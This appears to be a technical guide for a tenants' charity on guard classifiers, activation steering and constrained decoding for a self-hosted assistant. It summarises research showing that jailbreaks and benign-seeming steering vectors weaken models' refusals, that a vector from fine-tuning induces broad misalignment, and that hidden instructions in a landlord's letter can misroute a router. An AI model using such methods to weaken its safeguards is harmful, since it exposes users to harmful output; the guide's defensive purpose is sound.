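A safety classifier's score can depend heavily on the test. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's F1 for classifying requests was 98.9% on HarmBench but 54.0% on ToxicChat. All of HarmBench's requests are harmful, so a classifier can't raise a false alarm on them. ToxicChat contains messages real people sent to a chatbot, and most of them are harmless.

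The collections also define harm differently. A guard can lose marks on one of them because its developer drew the line in another place.

Published tables can also contain mistakes. Sai and colleagues give Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 99.5% on the Aegis benchmark, but Liu and colleagues report 71.9%. Liu and colleagues report 99.5% for the same guard on a different benchmark, SimpleSafetyTests, so Sai and colleagues' figure may have come from the wrong column.

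For a deployer with unusual rules, it matters more whether a guard can apply a policy it was not trained on. Calvi and colleagues tested this with 52 narrow categories of harm. For each category, they paired a text that matched it with one that was harmful in a closely related way. When the category was physical violence, for example, the guard should flag an assault but not a kidnapping. gpt-oss-safeguard 20B scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%.

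Guards with fixed categories did much worse on this test. Llama Guard 4 scored 97.8% on the promotion of suicide but 0% on health risks and 1% on identity theft. The test penalises any guard that can't answer the particular question being tested, so the low score doesn't mean that Llama Guard 4 misses identity theft in general. But a charity worried about forged references still needs a guard that can answer that specific question.

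The test comes from Shieldstral's own developers. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues included Granite Guardian, PolicyLM or CoPE-B-S1, so the published scores don't allow a direct comparison of all the current guards.

### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful messages may make up half of a benchmark, but they are a much smaller share of the charity's traffic. Suppose that 20 of its 2,000 daily messages (1%) are harmful. These include the ten deliberate attacks assumed earlier, as well as threats and abuse typed in anger. Suppose also that a guard catches 85% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

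| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17 | 59 | 76 |
| Passed | 3 | 1,921 | 1,924 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Only 17 of the 76 alarms, about 22%, are right. The guard isn't especially inaccurate. It makes mistakes on a small share of the harmless messages, but there are 99 times as many of those as harmful ones. The general formula, in which p is the share of messages that are harmful and f is the share of harmless messages flagged, is:

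precision = p × recall ÷ [p × recall + (1 − p) × f]

On a test in which half of the messages were harmful, the same guard would have a precision of 97% and an F1 of 90%. On the charity's traffic, its F1 is 35%. If only 0.1% of the messages were harmful, about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

When harm is rare, reducing false alarms raises precision more than catching the last few harmful messages. If the guard caught all 20, precision would rise only from 22% to 25%. If it still caught 17 but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages instead of 3%, precision would rise to 46%. A supplier who advertises only a high recall therefore leaves out the false-alarm rate, which is the figure the charity most needs.

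### Choosing a threshold

Many guards output a score, and the deployer sets the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent people.

Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the deployer decides how to treat the controversial ones. Liu and colleagues tested the 8B version on requests, counting controversial requests as safe in one test and as unsafe in the other.

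| Setting | Recall | Share of all requests judged correctly | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (controversial counts as unsafe) | 94.9% | 85.8% | 76.5% |
| Loose (controversial counts as safe) | 78.0% | 91.4% | 83.7% |

For answers, the strict setting had a higher F1 than the loose one (81.3% vs. 79.1%). The charity might therefore use the loose setting for tenants' messages and the strict setting for the assistant's answers.

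A score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean an even chance of harm. The recommended thresholds for PolicyLM-1B are 0.115 for a deployer's own policy and 0.435 for deployers who want fewer false alarms. Baseten says a threshold of 0.5 would miss too much. Zentropi says no single calibration suits every service, because each has a different mix of content. The charity can first run the guard without blocking anyone and see which of its own messages score highest.

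The threshold can also depend on what happens when a message is flagged. The charity could use a low threshold to alert a caseworker to possible threats and a much higher one to block a message automatically.

### Who checks the alarms

Baseten advises using PolicyLM-1B for "Triage, not authority". The guard should send messages to a reviewer, and a person or a stronger model should make any decision with serious consequences. Reviewing the charity's 76 daily alarms at two minutes each would take about two and a half hours. ROOST offers an open-source review console called Coop for this, though a shared inbox might be enough for a charity with 30 staff.

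A second guard can shorten the queue. OpenAI uses this two-stage approach internally for subjects such as biology and self-harm, where a small, fast classifier picks out the relevant content and a slower reasoning model examines it. If the charity's second guard confirmed 90% of the correct alarms and dismissed 80% of the false ones, about 27 alarms a day would remain, and 56% of them would be correct. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because two guards trained on similar data tend to make some of the same mistakes. A second guard also can't catch the three harmful messages that the first one missed.

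A tenant in a live conversation may not have time to wait for review. The software can instead show the answer while the slower check runs, and stop the conversation if the check finds a problem, as OpenAI does in some cases. This suits mild harms, where a short delay in stopping the conversation does little damage. For content that nobody should see even briefly, the software has to wait for the check to finish before showing the answer.

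### What a blocked user should see

In the example, 59 of the 76 people whose messages the guard flags have done nothing wrong. If the charity blocks every flagged message, it should write the notice for an innocent reader. The notice could say, "Our automatic check stopped this message. The check sometimes makes mistakes. You can reword your question or call a caseworker on this number." The website should also keep the tenant's message in the text box, so that someone in distress doesn't have to type it again.

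The notice shouldn't accuse the tenant of anything or give the guard's exact score. An attacker could use the score to learn which wording changes lower it. If the guard flags self-harm or violence, the page should show the emergency numbers, because the writer may be the person in danger.

OpenAI trains its recent models to respond to a doubtful request with whatever part of an answer is safe, instead of refusing outright. The charity can't retrain its model, but it can let a borderline request through instead of blocking it, and have the output guard check the reply. A tenant who asks how to get past a lock might then receive an explanation of her right to return and the number of an emergency locksmith.

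### Languages other than English

A guard's average score can conceal very poor results in some languages. Calvi and colleagues broke down F1 by language on two multilingual collections, RTP-LX and PolyGuard. These are the scores for judging requests, with Qwen3Guard's averaged over its strict and loose settings:

| Language | WildGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 8B | Shieldstral 3B | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B |
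|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4% | 85.6% | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| Spanish | 80.8% | 84.3% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Arabic | 33.5% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| Indonesian | 41.8% | 65.1% | 55.5% | 78.5% |
| Languages not listed separately | 42.6% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 82.3% |

WildGuard and Shieldstral tied in English, but Shieldstral was 44 points ahead in Arabic. In Indonesian, gpt-oss-safeguard was 23 points ahead of Shieldstral, although both averaged 84.9% across all the text benchmarks. A charity whose tenants write in several languages should compare guards in those languages and ignore the overall ranking.

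The gap was much smaller when the guards judged answers. Shieldstral's F1 was 88.4% in English and 88.5% in the languages not listed separately, while WildGuard's fell from 86.0% to 72.0%. The answers may have been easier to judge than the requests, but this is still a reason to check the assistant's replies and not rely on an input guard alone. Nawal and colleagues found that main models also acted on more harmful requests in other languages, so the guard and the main model may both protect the same tenant less well.

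### Long conversations

Most benchmarks contain single requests or one request with one answer. Liu and colleagues say they have not yet tested longer dialogues. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier catches harm that builds up over several messages. For example, a user could ask what a landlord's reference usually contains, then ask for a polite sample, and finally ask the assistant to add a real landlord's name and address. Each message seems harmless if the classifier reads it alone.

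The guard can detect this only if the software gives it the earlier messages, and some guards can process only a little text at a time. PolicyLM-1B classifies single messages, and the message and the policy share a limit of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. Opir's limit in training was 4,096 tokens. Granite Guardian 4.1 can take about 8,000, enough for a short conversation but not for a long tenancy agreement. Software that cuts off the excess without warning would leave part of the text unchecked, so the charity should find out how its own software handles text over the limit.

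gpt-oss-safeguard can classify whole chats. The charity could run it overnight on the day's longer conversations, when nobody is waiting for an answer. It would find the forged reference too late to stop it, but in time to suspend the account.

### Harm that depends on context

Ponak and colleagues recall that in 1996, residents of Scunthorpe, England, couldn't sign up for the internet service AOL because its profanity filter blocked a four-letter string in the town's name. Modern classifiers rarely fail so crudely, but they still flag harmless prompts because of their subject. Baseten reports that PolicyLM-1B flags too many harmless prompts written to look unsafe, and that raising the threshold reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

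Victims are the people the charity serves who are most at risk from this error. A tenant might write, "My partner says he'll kill me if I leave. Can the council rehouse me?" A standard question in Calvi and colleagues' test is "Does this message contain physical violence or assault?", and a guard could reasonably answer yes to her message. It would be better for the charity to have the guard check whether the writer is threatening someone or wants help to hurt someone. The charity should then test that question on invented messages from both victims and abusers, because a model like PolicyLM-1B may not distinguish between the two.

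The same words can also be acceptable on one service and harmful on another. Calvi and colleagues contrast a tool for cybersecurity researchers with a platform for mental health support. A guard with fixed categories classifies the same text the same way on both. According to Sai and colleagues, guards that classify in a single pass are often brittle when the right decision depends on context.

False statements are a more serious gap, because a wrong answer may contain nothing that looks harmful. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal, and the assistant says no. Digoxin is a heart drug that can kill in overdose. Their guard classified the answer as harmless, and the explanation generated for the verdict described the answer as factual information.

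The charity's equivalent is a polite, confident reply that a tenant may stop paying rent until the boiler works. A guard that looks for violence, hatred or crime isn't designed to flag it. Granite Guardian's groundedness check is better suited because it compares the answer with documents the charity supplies, such as its leaflet on repairs. It can flag advice that the leaflet doesn't support, but it may pass an answer that repeats an outdated rule from the leaflet.

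## Can activation steering serve as a safeguard?

Activation steering can make a model refuse more often or answer more honestly. Unlike a guard model, which can only pass or block an answer, steering changes what the model writes. But the simple version changes harmless answers too, and even a steering vector made for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals. The charity would have to test for both problems every time it changed models.

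### Building a steering vector

The deployer starts with pairs of texts that differ in one respect. For a refusal vector, the charity could take 100 requests and give each one two endings, one in which the assistant declines and one in which it agrees. The software runs the model on every text and records the activations at one layer, usually a list of several thousand numbers per text. It then averages the differences. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, write this as:

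v = (1/N) × Σ [h(p, y₊) − h(p, y₋)]

N is the number of pairs, p is a request, y₊ is the ending that shows the wanted behaviour, and y₋ is the ending that doesn't. The result equals the difference between the two groups' averages. When the model answers real messages, the engine adds αv to h at the chosen layer.

Building a steering vector requires no training. The software runs the model, then subtracts and averages the resulting activations. llama.cpp includes a program that builds a vector from contrasting prompts, and the README that Debian distributes shows it working on a compressed model file of the kind small deployers often use.

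The charity needs access to the activations, and it has to find a suitable layer and steering strength α by testing. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested steering at the layers of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80. Steering towards honesty worked best around layer 26, and steering towards compassion worked best at layer 29. Just beyond layer 30, strong constant steering towards compassion severely damaged the model's text.

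### A worked example

Suppose that each activation had only two numbers. The charity records (5, 3) and (3, 5) for two texts in which the assistant declines, and (3, −1) and (−1, 1) for two in which it agrees. The averages are (4, 4) and (1, 0), so:

v = (4, 4) − (1, 0) = (3, 4)

This vector has a length of 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation's refusal score is its position along that direction, which is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The two averages have scores of 5.6 and 0.6. We assume that the model declines whenever the score is above the midpoint, 3.1.

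Suppose a model receives two messages, a disguised request for a forged reference and a tenant's question about getting past her own lock.

| Strength α | Forged reference: activation | Score | Lock question: activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 1) | 2.9 | (2.5, 4) | 4.7 |
| 1 | (5, 3) | 5.4 | (4, 6) | 7.2 |

Without steering, the model answers both requests. At a strength of 0.5, it refuses the tenant's request but still writes the forgery, and at 1 it refuses both. No strength makes it refuse only the forgery, because adding αv raises every score by the same amount, 5α. In this simple model, constant steering has the same limitation as the stricter system prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested. In a real model, the steered activations pass through further layers, so the effect is less regular.

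### Why constant steering harms ordinary answers

Besides causing needless refusals, steering can change other qualities of a model's answers, because the model represents many qualities in the same activations and their directions overlap. In the example, steering at full strength adds 3 to the first number of every activation. If a high first number also made the model write more formally, every tenant would get a more formal answer.

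*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured such unintended changes. On Gemma-2-9B, adding a vector strongly enough to make the model comply with harmful requests 30–40% of the time lowered performance by 10–20%. These figures measure the side effects of strong steering, not how well steering protects against misuse. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on each of six benchmarks fell as the paper's measure of collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

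One way to reduce the damage steering does to an answer is to choose, among all the changes that move an activation far enough in the wanted direction, the one that disturbs the other directions least. At the same attack success rate, accuracy was up to 20% better with this method than with simply adding a steering vector. The method doesn't identify which answers need steering.

### Steering only some requests

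Conditional steering adds the vector only when a test of the activations suggests that the request needs it. The test is often a probe, a small classifier that reads activations instead of text. A linear probe gives each number in the activation a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Someone has to train w and b on labelled examples, but an ordinary computer can do it because w and b contain only a few thousand numbers, compared with billions of weights in the model.

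Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, describes three designs:

- **CAST** compares the activation with a reference for harmless messages, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Mitra's version, the engine adds the vector if the similarity is below 0.3.
- **AlphaSteer** calculates a different correction for each activation, h′ = h + λΔPh. The matrix P turns activations typical of harmless messages into nearly zero, so those messages receive almost no correction. The matrix Δ, which comes from training, turns whatever remains into a push towards refusal, and λ sets the strength.
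- **Probe-gated steering** runs a linear probe at one layer and adds the full refusal vector at a later layer if the probe's score is above 0.3.

Suppose the reference vector for harmless messages in the worked example is (1, 3). The lock question has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to this vector, and the request for a forged reference has a similarity of −0.14. CAST would therefore steer the model only on the forgery request. At a strength of 1, the model would decline that request and answer the tenant's lock question.

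Real messages don't separate so neatly, and a probe makes the same kinds of mistake as a guard model. If it were as accurate as the guard in the earlier example, each day it would make the engine steer 59 harmless messages towards refusal, and it would miss three harmful ones. The tenants who sent those harmless messages would see an ordinary refusal in the assistant's own words. Unless the software recorded the probe's result, it would have no signal to show them the caseworkers' number.

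Another limit would remain even with better data. Mitra argues that if a method steers only when an activation looks unlike harmless ones at a single layer, it can't respond to a harmful message whose activation looks harmless at that layer. This follows almost directly from the method's definition, but it doesn't establish how hard such messages are to write.

Mitra also set out to establish which design works best. The June 2026 version of the paper compared no defence, constant steering and the three conditional designs on seven models of 7 to 31 billion parameters, using five types of attack. In November, Mitra added a notice that the empirical results "are not supported" because of errors in the evaluation code. The published success rates, including any quoted elsewhere, are therefore no evidence for or against any of the methods. The definitions and the argument about harmless-looking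 messages don't depend on the faulty code.

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence for conditional steering. Its method trains small neural networks on activations from safe and unsafe answers to define a safe region. When an activation moves outside that region, the software makes the smallest change that steers it back towards the region. In tests on four model families and ten attacks, this substantially reduced attack success rates. The models kept their general abilities and avoided the excessive refusals that fixed vectors caused.

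The method has mathematical guarantees, but they hold only if the trained networks have correctly learned what is unsafe. The charity would also need a set of answers labelled safe or unsafe, and would have to record its own model's activations for each one.

### Keeping answers coherent

In April 2026, Herbster and colleagues tested whether steering could correct a model's behaviour without spoiling its writing. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to hide their mistakes or dismiss people's feelings, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. Each steering vector came from only 50 scenarios.

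They compared constant steering with two selective methods that check every token. One of these, Steer-to-Target-Projection, uses the rule:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)u if ρ < m; otherwise h′ = h

The direction u has length 1 and points towards honesty. ρ is the token's position along u, m is the boundary between honest and dishonest activations, and s is a position typical of honest activations. A token on the honest side does not change. The other method, Steer-to-Mirror-Projection, moves a token across the boundary in proportion to how far it was on the dishonest side.

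A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. On Llama, all three methods raised honesty to about 62–77, with coherence at about 87–89. Compassion reached about 71–78, with coherence at about 87–95. These single-answer results gave little reason to prefer one method over the others.

In conversations of five or ten turns, constant steering made the model repeat itself a great deal, both within and between answers, while the selective methods caused much less repetition. A deployer who tested only single questions would miss the repetition that a tenant would notice in a long conversation. Constant steering also damaged general ability the most. The mirror method damaged it the least, and the target method reduced it only when steering Llama towards honesty.

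These rules suit qualities that every answer should have, but most answers shouldn't be refusals. Both messages in the worked example score below 3.1, so a rule that corrected every low score would make the model refuse the tenant as well as the forger. For refusals, the charity would still need a separate test of whether the request is harmful.

The benefit for tone may also be small. The target was the behaviour that a good system prompt produced without steering, and the charity can write that prompt instead. Steering is more useful when the fault isn't in the prompt. The same honesty vector raised scores on a standard honesty benchmark and restored honesty in a model that harmful fine-tuning had corrupted.

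### Harmless vectors that weaken refusals

Li and colleagues tested steering vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy, none of them explicitly about refusal, on six models with about 3 to 32 billion parameters. When they sent harmful requests in plain words, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Under two simple jailbreaks, steering often raised the rate by more than 30 points. The largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50.

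Some vectors had large effects even without a jailbreak. Qwen 14B gave harmful answers to 4% of plain harmful requests before steering and 42% after steering towards "self-awareness". Adding a simple jailbreak raised this to 80%.

A vector's name did not reliably predict its effect. Unsurprisingly, steering towards sycophancy generally raised the attack success rate, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems lowered it. The vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction was a much better predictor. Under one of the jailbreaks, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen 3B.

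The two-number example shows how this happens. Suppose the charity adds a formatting vector, w = (−3, 1). It lowers every refusal score by 1, because 0.6 × (−3) + 0.8 × 1 = −1. A harmful request that scored 3.6 now scores 2.6, and the model answers it. Li and colleagues tried removing the part of a vector that lies along the refusal direction. In the example, this changes w to (−2.4, 1.8), which does not change the refusal score when added. In their tests, the removal consistently reduced the vector's effect on attack success, but the deployer has to find the refusal direction first.

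In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two steering vectors that a well-meaning deployer might want. One reduced needless refusals, and the other made the model answer in JSON. Both worked on three older models.

| Measure | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, without steering | 9% | 2% | 18% |
| Harmless requests refused, with the compliance vector | 6% | 0% | 1% |
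| Valid JSON, without steering | 61% | 63% | 69% |
| Valid JSON, with the formatting vector | 74% | 69% | 81% |

They then sent 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. All three models gave more harmful answers after steering towards compliance, and steering with formatting vectors also weakened safety. When automated jailbreak tools rewrote the requests, attack success rates rose above 80% and in some cases reached almost 99%. The tools could only send messages and read the answers, as a hostile user of the charity's website could.

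The first result is unsurprising, because a vector that suppresses refusals is bound to suppress some appropriate ones. The formatting result is more worrying, because few organizations would think to run a safety test after changing the output format. Xiong and colleagues suggest that both vectors make the model less likely to begin with the words of a refusal, and that the opening shapes the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues found larger shifts in the bigger Qwen models than in the smaller ones, though newer models may resist this better.

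A steering vector made by someone else could also make a model harmful. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, then took a vector from the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original. Adding this vector to the original model produced harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, most of them unrelated to code. The answers were fluent and contained few traces of code. The charity couldn't recognise a harmful vector by looking at the file, which is only a list of numbers, so it should treat a vector from a stranger as it would treat a program from a stranger.

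### Which engines support steering in late 2026

| Engine | Support for steering | Control over when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Built in | No conditional option |
| llamafile | Passes options to its bundled copy of llama.cpp | Same as the bundled copy |
| vLLM | Through plug-ins | Settings can differ for each request |
| SGLang | Can attach the deployer's code to parts of the model | Depends on the code the deployer writes |

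llama.cpp is the easiest to use. Besides the option for adding a control vector, Debian's *llama-server* manual page lists options for setting its strength and choosing a range of layers. These options describe constant steering, so they bring the problems that conditional methods try to avoid. llamafile hands such options on to the engine inside it, according to *CLI Arguments and Flags*.

The vLLM Hook plug-in from Ko and colleagues lets each request to a live vLLM server override the configured steering vector, layers and strength. The charity's software could therefore call a guard model first and turn steering on only for flagged messages, without a probe. The deployer has to build the vector with another tool. A second plug-in, vLLM-Lens, also accepts vectors with individual requests (PyPI, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*), but it ran about 20% slower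 than plain vLLM in a test that recorded activations (*vLLM-Lens*).

SGLang requires more work because deployers would have to write the steering code themselves. Its *Model Hooks* page describes how to attach code that runs each time the model computes a token, but presents this as a way to log, debug and export activations. Vauban, a specialist tool built on the MLX framework, offers both constant steering and CAST. Its documentation calls the constant version "blunt" and suggests it for quick experiments.

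Writing a hook by hand takes detailed knowledge of the engine. vLLM stores the activations of a layer in two parts, and *VERS* (2026) had to use a hook that edits their sum. In a model that divides its layers into specialised "experts", the hook also has to make its edit after the engine combines the experts' outputs.

A speed optimisation called CUDA graphs can also disable steering. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) warns that it stops ordinary hooks from running, so its sample code turns the optimisation off. If the charity forgot to do this, the model would keep answering without steering. The sample code also reads the last row of the engine's table, which works for one prompt at a time, but on a busy server that row might belong to someone else's message. vLLM Hook handles both problems, which is a good reason to use a maintained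 plug-in instead of copying sample code.

### Could the charity maintain it?

A volunteer with some programming experience could probably load a vector into llama.cpp in an afternoon, but keeping it safe is harder. Someone would have to choose the layer and strength, read enough long conversations to notice repetition, and measure attack success and false refusals with steering on and off. The tests would have to include jailbreaks, since testing only plain harmful requests would miss some of the damage. A vector fits one model, so the charity would have to repeat most of this work whenever it switched to a newer one. A guard model also needs testing, but it can stay in place when the main model changes.

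Supporters of steering expect packaging to remove most of this work. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering should count as a normal way to adapt a model, alongside prompting and fine-tuning. It needs little data or computing power, its effects are fairly specific, and the deployer can switch it off at once. However, they rate its ease of use as mixed and that of prompting as good.

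In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) want developers to build and share configurations, so that one expert's work on a popular model could serve thousands of deployers. *EasySteer* (2025) already provides steering built on vLLM, with ready-made vectors for eight application areas. If the developer of an open-weight model published a tested refusal vector along with the weights, the charity would only have to install it.

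This is mechanically plausible, but researchers disagree about whether a vector that one group has tested remains reliable elsewhere. Ostermann and colleagues consider steering reliable enough across models and tasks to be useful. Li and colleagues point to earlier studies in which its effects varied widely and carried over poorly to new kinds of text, and in which it often worked no better than a simple prompt. They also found that side effects depend on the model and may stay hidden until someone tries a jailbreak. A package would therefore have to include safety results for the charity's exact model, and the charity would still have to check that the vector worked with its own system prompt.

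Reading activations may become practical sooner than changing them. Probes don't change the model's answers, so they can't weaken its refusals. Khatri regards probes as a complement to guards that read text, because probes use different evidence and can check every token. Ko and colleagues include examples of probes that estimate, before the model writes anything, how likely it is to invent an answer. If someone first trained a probe like this on labelled answers from the charity's own model, it might catch some of the confident but false advice that a guard model misses.

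For now, the charity is better off spending its limited time on choosing a good model and testing a guard. It could reconsider steering if a maintained package offered a conditional refusal vector for its exact model, with attack success and false refusal rates measured with and without the vector. Even then, it should keep the guard, because steering only makes a refusal more likely.

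## What can constraints on decoding guarantee?

A decoding constraint can guarantee the form of an answer, such as one label from a fixed list, but not that the answer is true or harmless. For some of the charity's tasks, guaranteeing the form is enough, because a program that can output only six labels can't output a forged reference.

The constraint acts after the model has given every token v in its vocabulary a score ℓ(v). The engine converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, in which the sum covers every token w:

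p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) ÷ Σ exp(ℓ(w))

The engine then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. A hard constraint removes some tokens from the choice, while a soft constraint only raises or lowers their probabilities.

### Forbidding tokens

Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord has changed the locks", and the charity wants a one-word label for the message. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model's vocabulary has only five tokens. The engine blocks two of them and rescales the probabilities of the other three so that they add up to 100%.

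| Token | Score | Probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 52.1% | No | 0% |
| I | 2 | 19.2% | No | 0% |
| eviction | 2 | 19.2% | Yes | 66.5% |
| repairs | 1 | 7.0% | Yes | 24.5% |
| caseworker | 0 | 2.6% | Yes | 9.0% |

"Eviction" is 2.7 times as likely as "repairs" both before and after the constraint is applied. But the constraint discards 71% of the model's original probability, most of it on "The", which would have begun an ordinary sentence.

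For longer outputs, the engine computes a new token mask at every step. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) describes the mask as a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens can come next and keep the text valid. If one of the labels is "rent arrears", the mask after "rent" allows only the start of "arrears". Grammars and JSON schemas work the same way, with more complicated rules. A length limit is simpler, because the engine stops generating at the limit.

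*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that any output completed under such a mask obeys the grammar. A system prompt can't guarantee this because it only shifts probabilities. However, *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the mask doesn't guarantee that the output will finish or that its meaning will be correct. For example, a length limit can cut off a JSON object halfway.

Masking can also distort the choice between valid answers, because it checks whether a token can lead to a valid answer but not how likely the model is to finish that answer. Suppose the labels include "court date" and "repairs", and the model starts with "court" 60% of the time and "repairs" 40%. After "court", it would write "order" 99% of the time and "date" 1%. "Court order" isn't a label, so the mask forces "date", and the charity gets "court date" for 60% of such messages. If the model wrote freely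 and the software kept only valid labels, "court date" would make up 1.5% of those kept. Listing the labels in the prompt should help, and vLLM's *Structured Outputs* recommends describing the required format there even when the engine enforces it.

### A router and an adviser

The charity could use its model as an adviser, which writes a reply to each tenant, or as a router, which outputs one of six labels for each message. Five of the labels are topics: eviction, repairs, rent arrears, deposits and court date. The sixth is "caseworker". Ordinary software then shows the tenant a page the charity's staff wrote on that topic or, if the label is "caseworker", passes the message to a person.

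A hostile user who completely defeats the router's system prompt, or a landlord who hides instructions in a letter, still gets one of six results that the charity approved in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the action-selector pattern. The model chooses among predefined actions and never receives their results. The paper considers this pattern immune to prompt injection, in the sense that outside text can't make the system do anything other than the predefined actions.

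A hidden line can still make the system choose the wrong label. An eviction letter could be labelled "repairs", and the tenant might lose several days reading about repairs. The harm depends on what the labels trigger. The charity should print the caseworkers' number on every page and make sure that no label can close a case or send a letter.

Most of this protection comes from the short list of actions, not the mask. The software could let the model write anything, compare the result with the six labels, and treat everything else as "caseworker". This would be just as secure, and it would work on a rented endpoint without decoding constraints. The mask makes the router more reliable, since fewer messages go to a caseworker just because the model added a full stop or an explanation.

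A constraint can do much less for the adviser. An answer limited to 200 words can still contain a forged reference, and a grammar can't distinguish good legal advice from bad. Forbidding dangerous words doesn't work well because the model can use a synonym or build the word from smaller tokens, and a tenant describing violence may need an answer that contains the word. The adviser therefore needs a guard model as well. The router can't give personal answers, but its guarantee is much stronger. The charity could use both, with the router sending only suitable questions to the adviser.

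### A valid way to decline

A refusal usually starts with a word such as "I" or "Sorry". If the mask forbids those words, the model can't refuse, however well the developer trained it to. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a hosted service that reports refusals separately from the structured answer. The charity runs its own server, so it has to include a way to decline among the valid outputs, such as the router's "caseworker" label. Without that label, the router would have to file a message from a suicidal tenant under one of the five housing topics.

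Including the label doesn't ensure that the model uses it often enough. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models on 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could handle, and on the same 200 requests with ten unsuitable tools. The prompt told the model to answer "None" if nothing fitted, and the mask always allowed that answer. The table shows how the mask changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with letting the model write freely.

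| Model | Declining correctly, English | Declining correctly, Korean | Choosing the right tool, English | Choosing the right tool, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −29.5 | −0.5 | +17.0 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −26.5 | −24.5 | +11.2 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | −8.8 | +1.5 | +59.6 | +62.7 |

The models got better at choosing a tool but mostly worse at declining. The changes of −0.5 and +1.5 are too small to distinguish from zero. Lee also tested unmasked answers that stopped after one line. Adding the mask turned 698 wrong answers into correct declines, but 545 of those had contained no readable answer, so the mask mainly made the output readable and did not improve the model's judgement. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar loss in declining for Qwen2.5-3B, whose score on requests with no suitable tool fell from 83.6% to 60.9% under a fixed list.

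If 100 of the charity's daily messages fitted none of the five topics, a fall of 8.8 points would misdirect about nine more of them each day. Lee's full comparison only covers models up to four billion parameters, and the charity would probably use a larger one, which may lose less. The charity should still test the router on plenty of messages that belong to no topic. It could also log how much probability the mask discards. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that this amount barely predicted damage to the answer below about 48%, but predicted it strongly above that.

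Forms with many fields need the same option in each field. If the charity extracts the rent, deposit and end date from a tenancy agreement using a schema that requires all three, the model will produce an end date even if the agreement has none. *ExtractBench* (2026) observes that a model working from a prompt alone can skip a difficult field, whereas an enforced schema doesn't allow a partial answer. The writing tutor in *Prober.ai* (2026) avoids this by letting the model leave a quotation empty. Its software also deletes any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the student's essay. The charity could check clauses quoted from a tenancy agreement in the same way.

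### What a free-text field gives back

Suppose a caseworker asks for the router's output to include a "notes" field in which the model summarises the problem. The output is still valid JSON with one of six labels, but the notes field can now contain a forged reference, wrong legal advice or an instruction copied from the landlord's letter.

*Decode-Time Grammars* measures the size of this change by how much freedom, in bits, a mask leaves. Fixed text leaves zero bits, and each unrestricted token leaves log₂ of the vocabulary size. A choice between six labels leaves 2.6 bits. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, a 200-token notes field leaves up to 3,400 bits.

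A notes field is also less dangerous if only a caseworker sees it than if the website shows it to tenants or passes it to another program. The charity doesn't need the model to write notes here, because the software can attach the tenant's own message. If the charity needs more than a label, it can use narrow fields such as a date, an amount or a case number from an existing list.

### Valid answers that are wrong

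*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. With constrained decoding, every output matched the required schema, compared with 78.6% to 100% of outputs without it, depending on the model. The content often improved too. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 98.6% with the XGrammar library. In a receipt-reading task, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text instead of numbers, and the constraint corrected this completely.

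Other errors remained under the constraint. One task required a web search followed by an email, and Qwen3-0.6B left out the email with or without the constraint. Llama 3.2 1B included both steps and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

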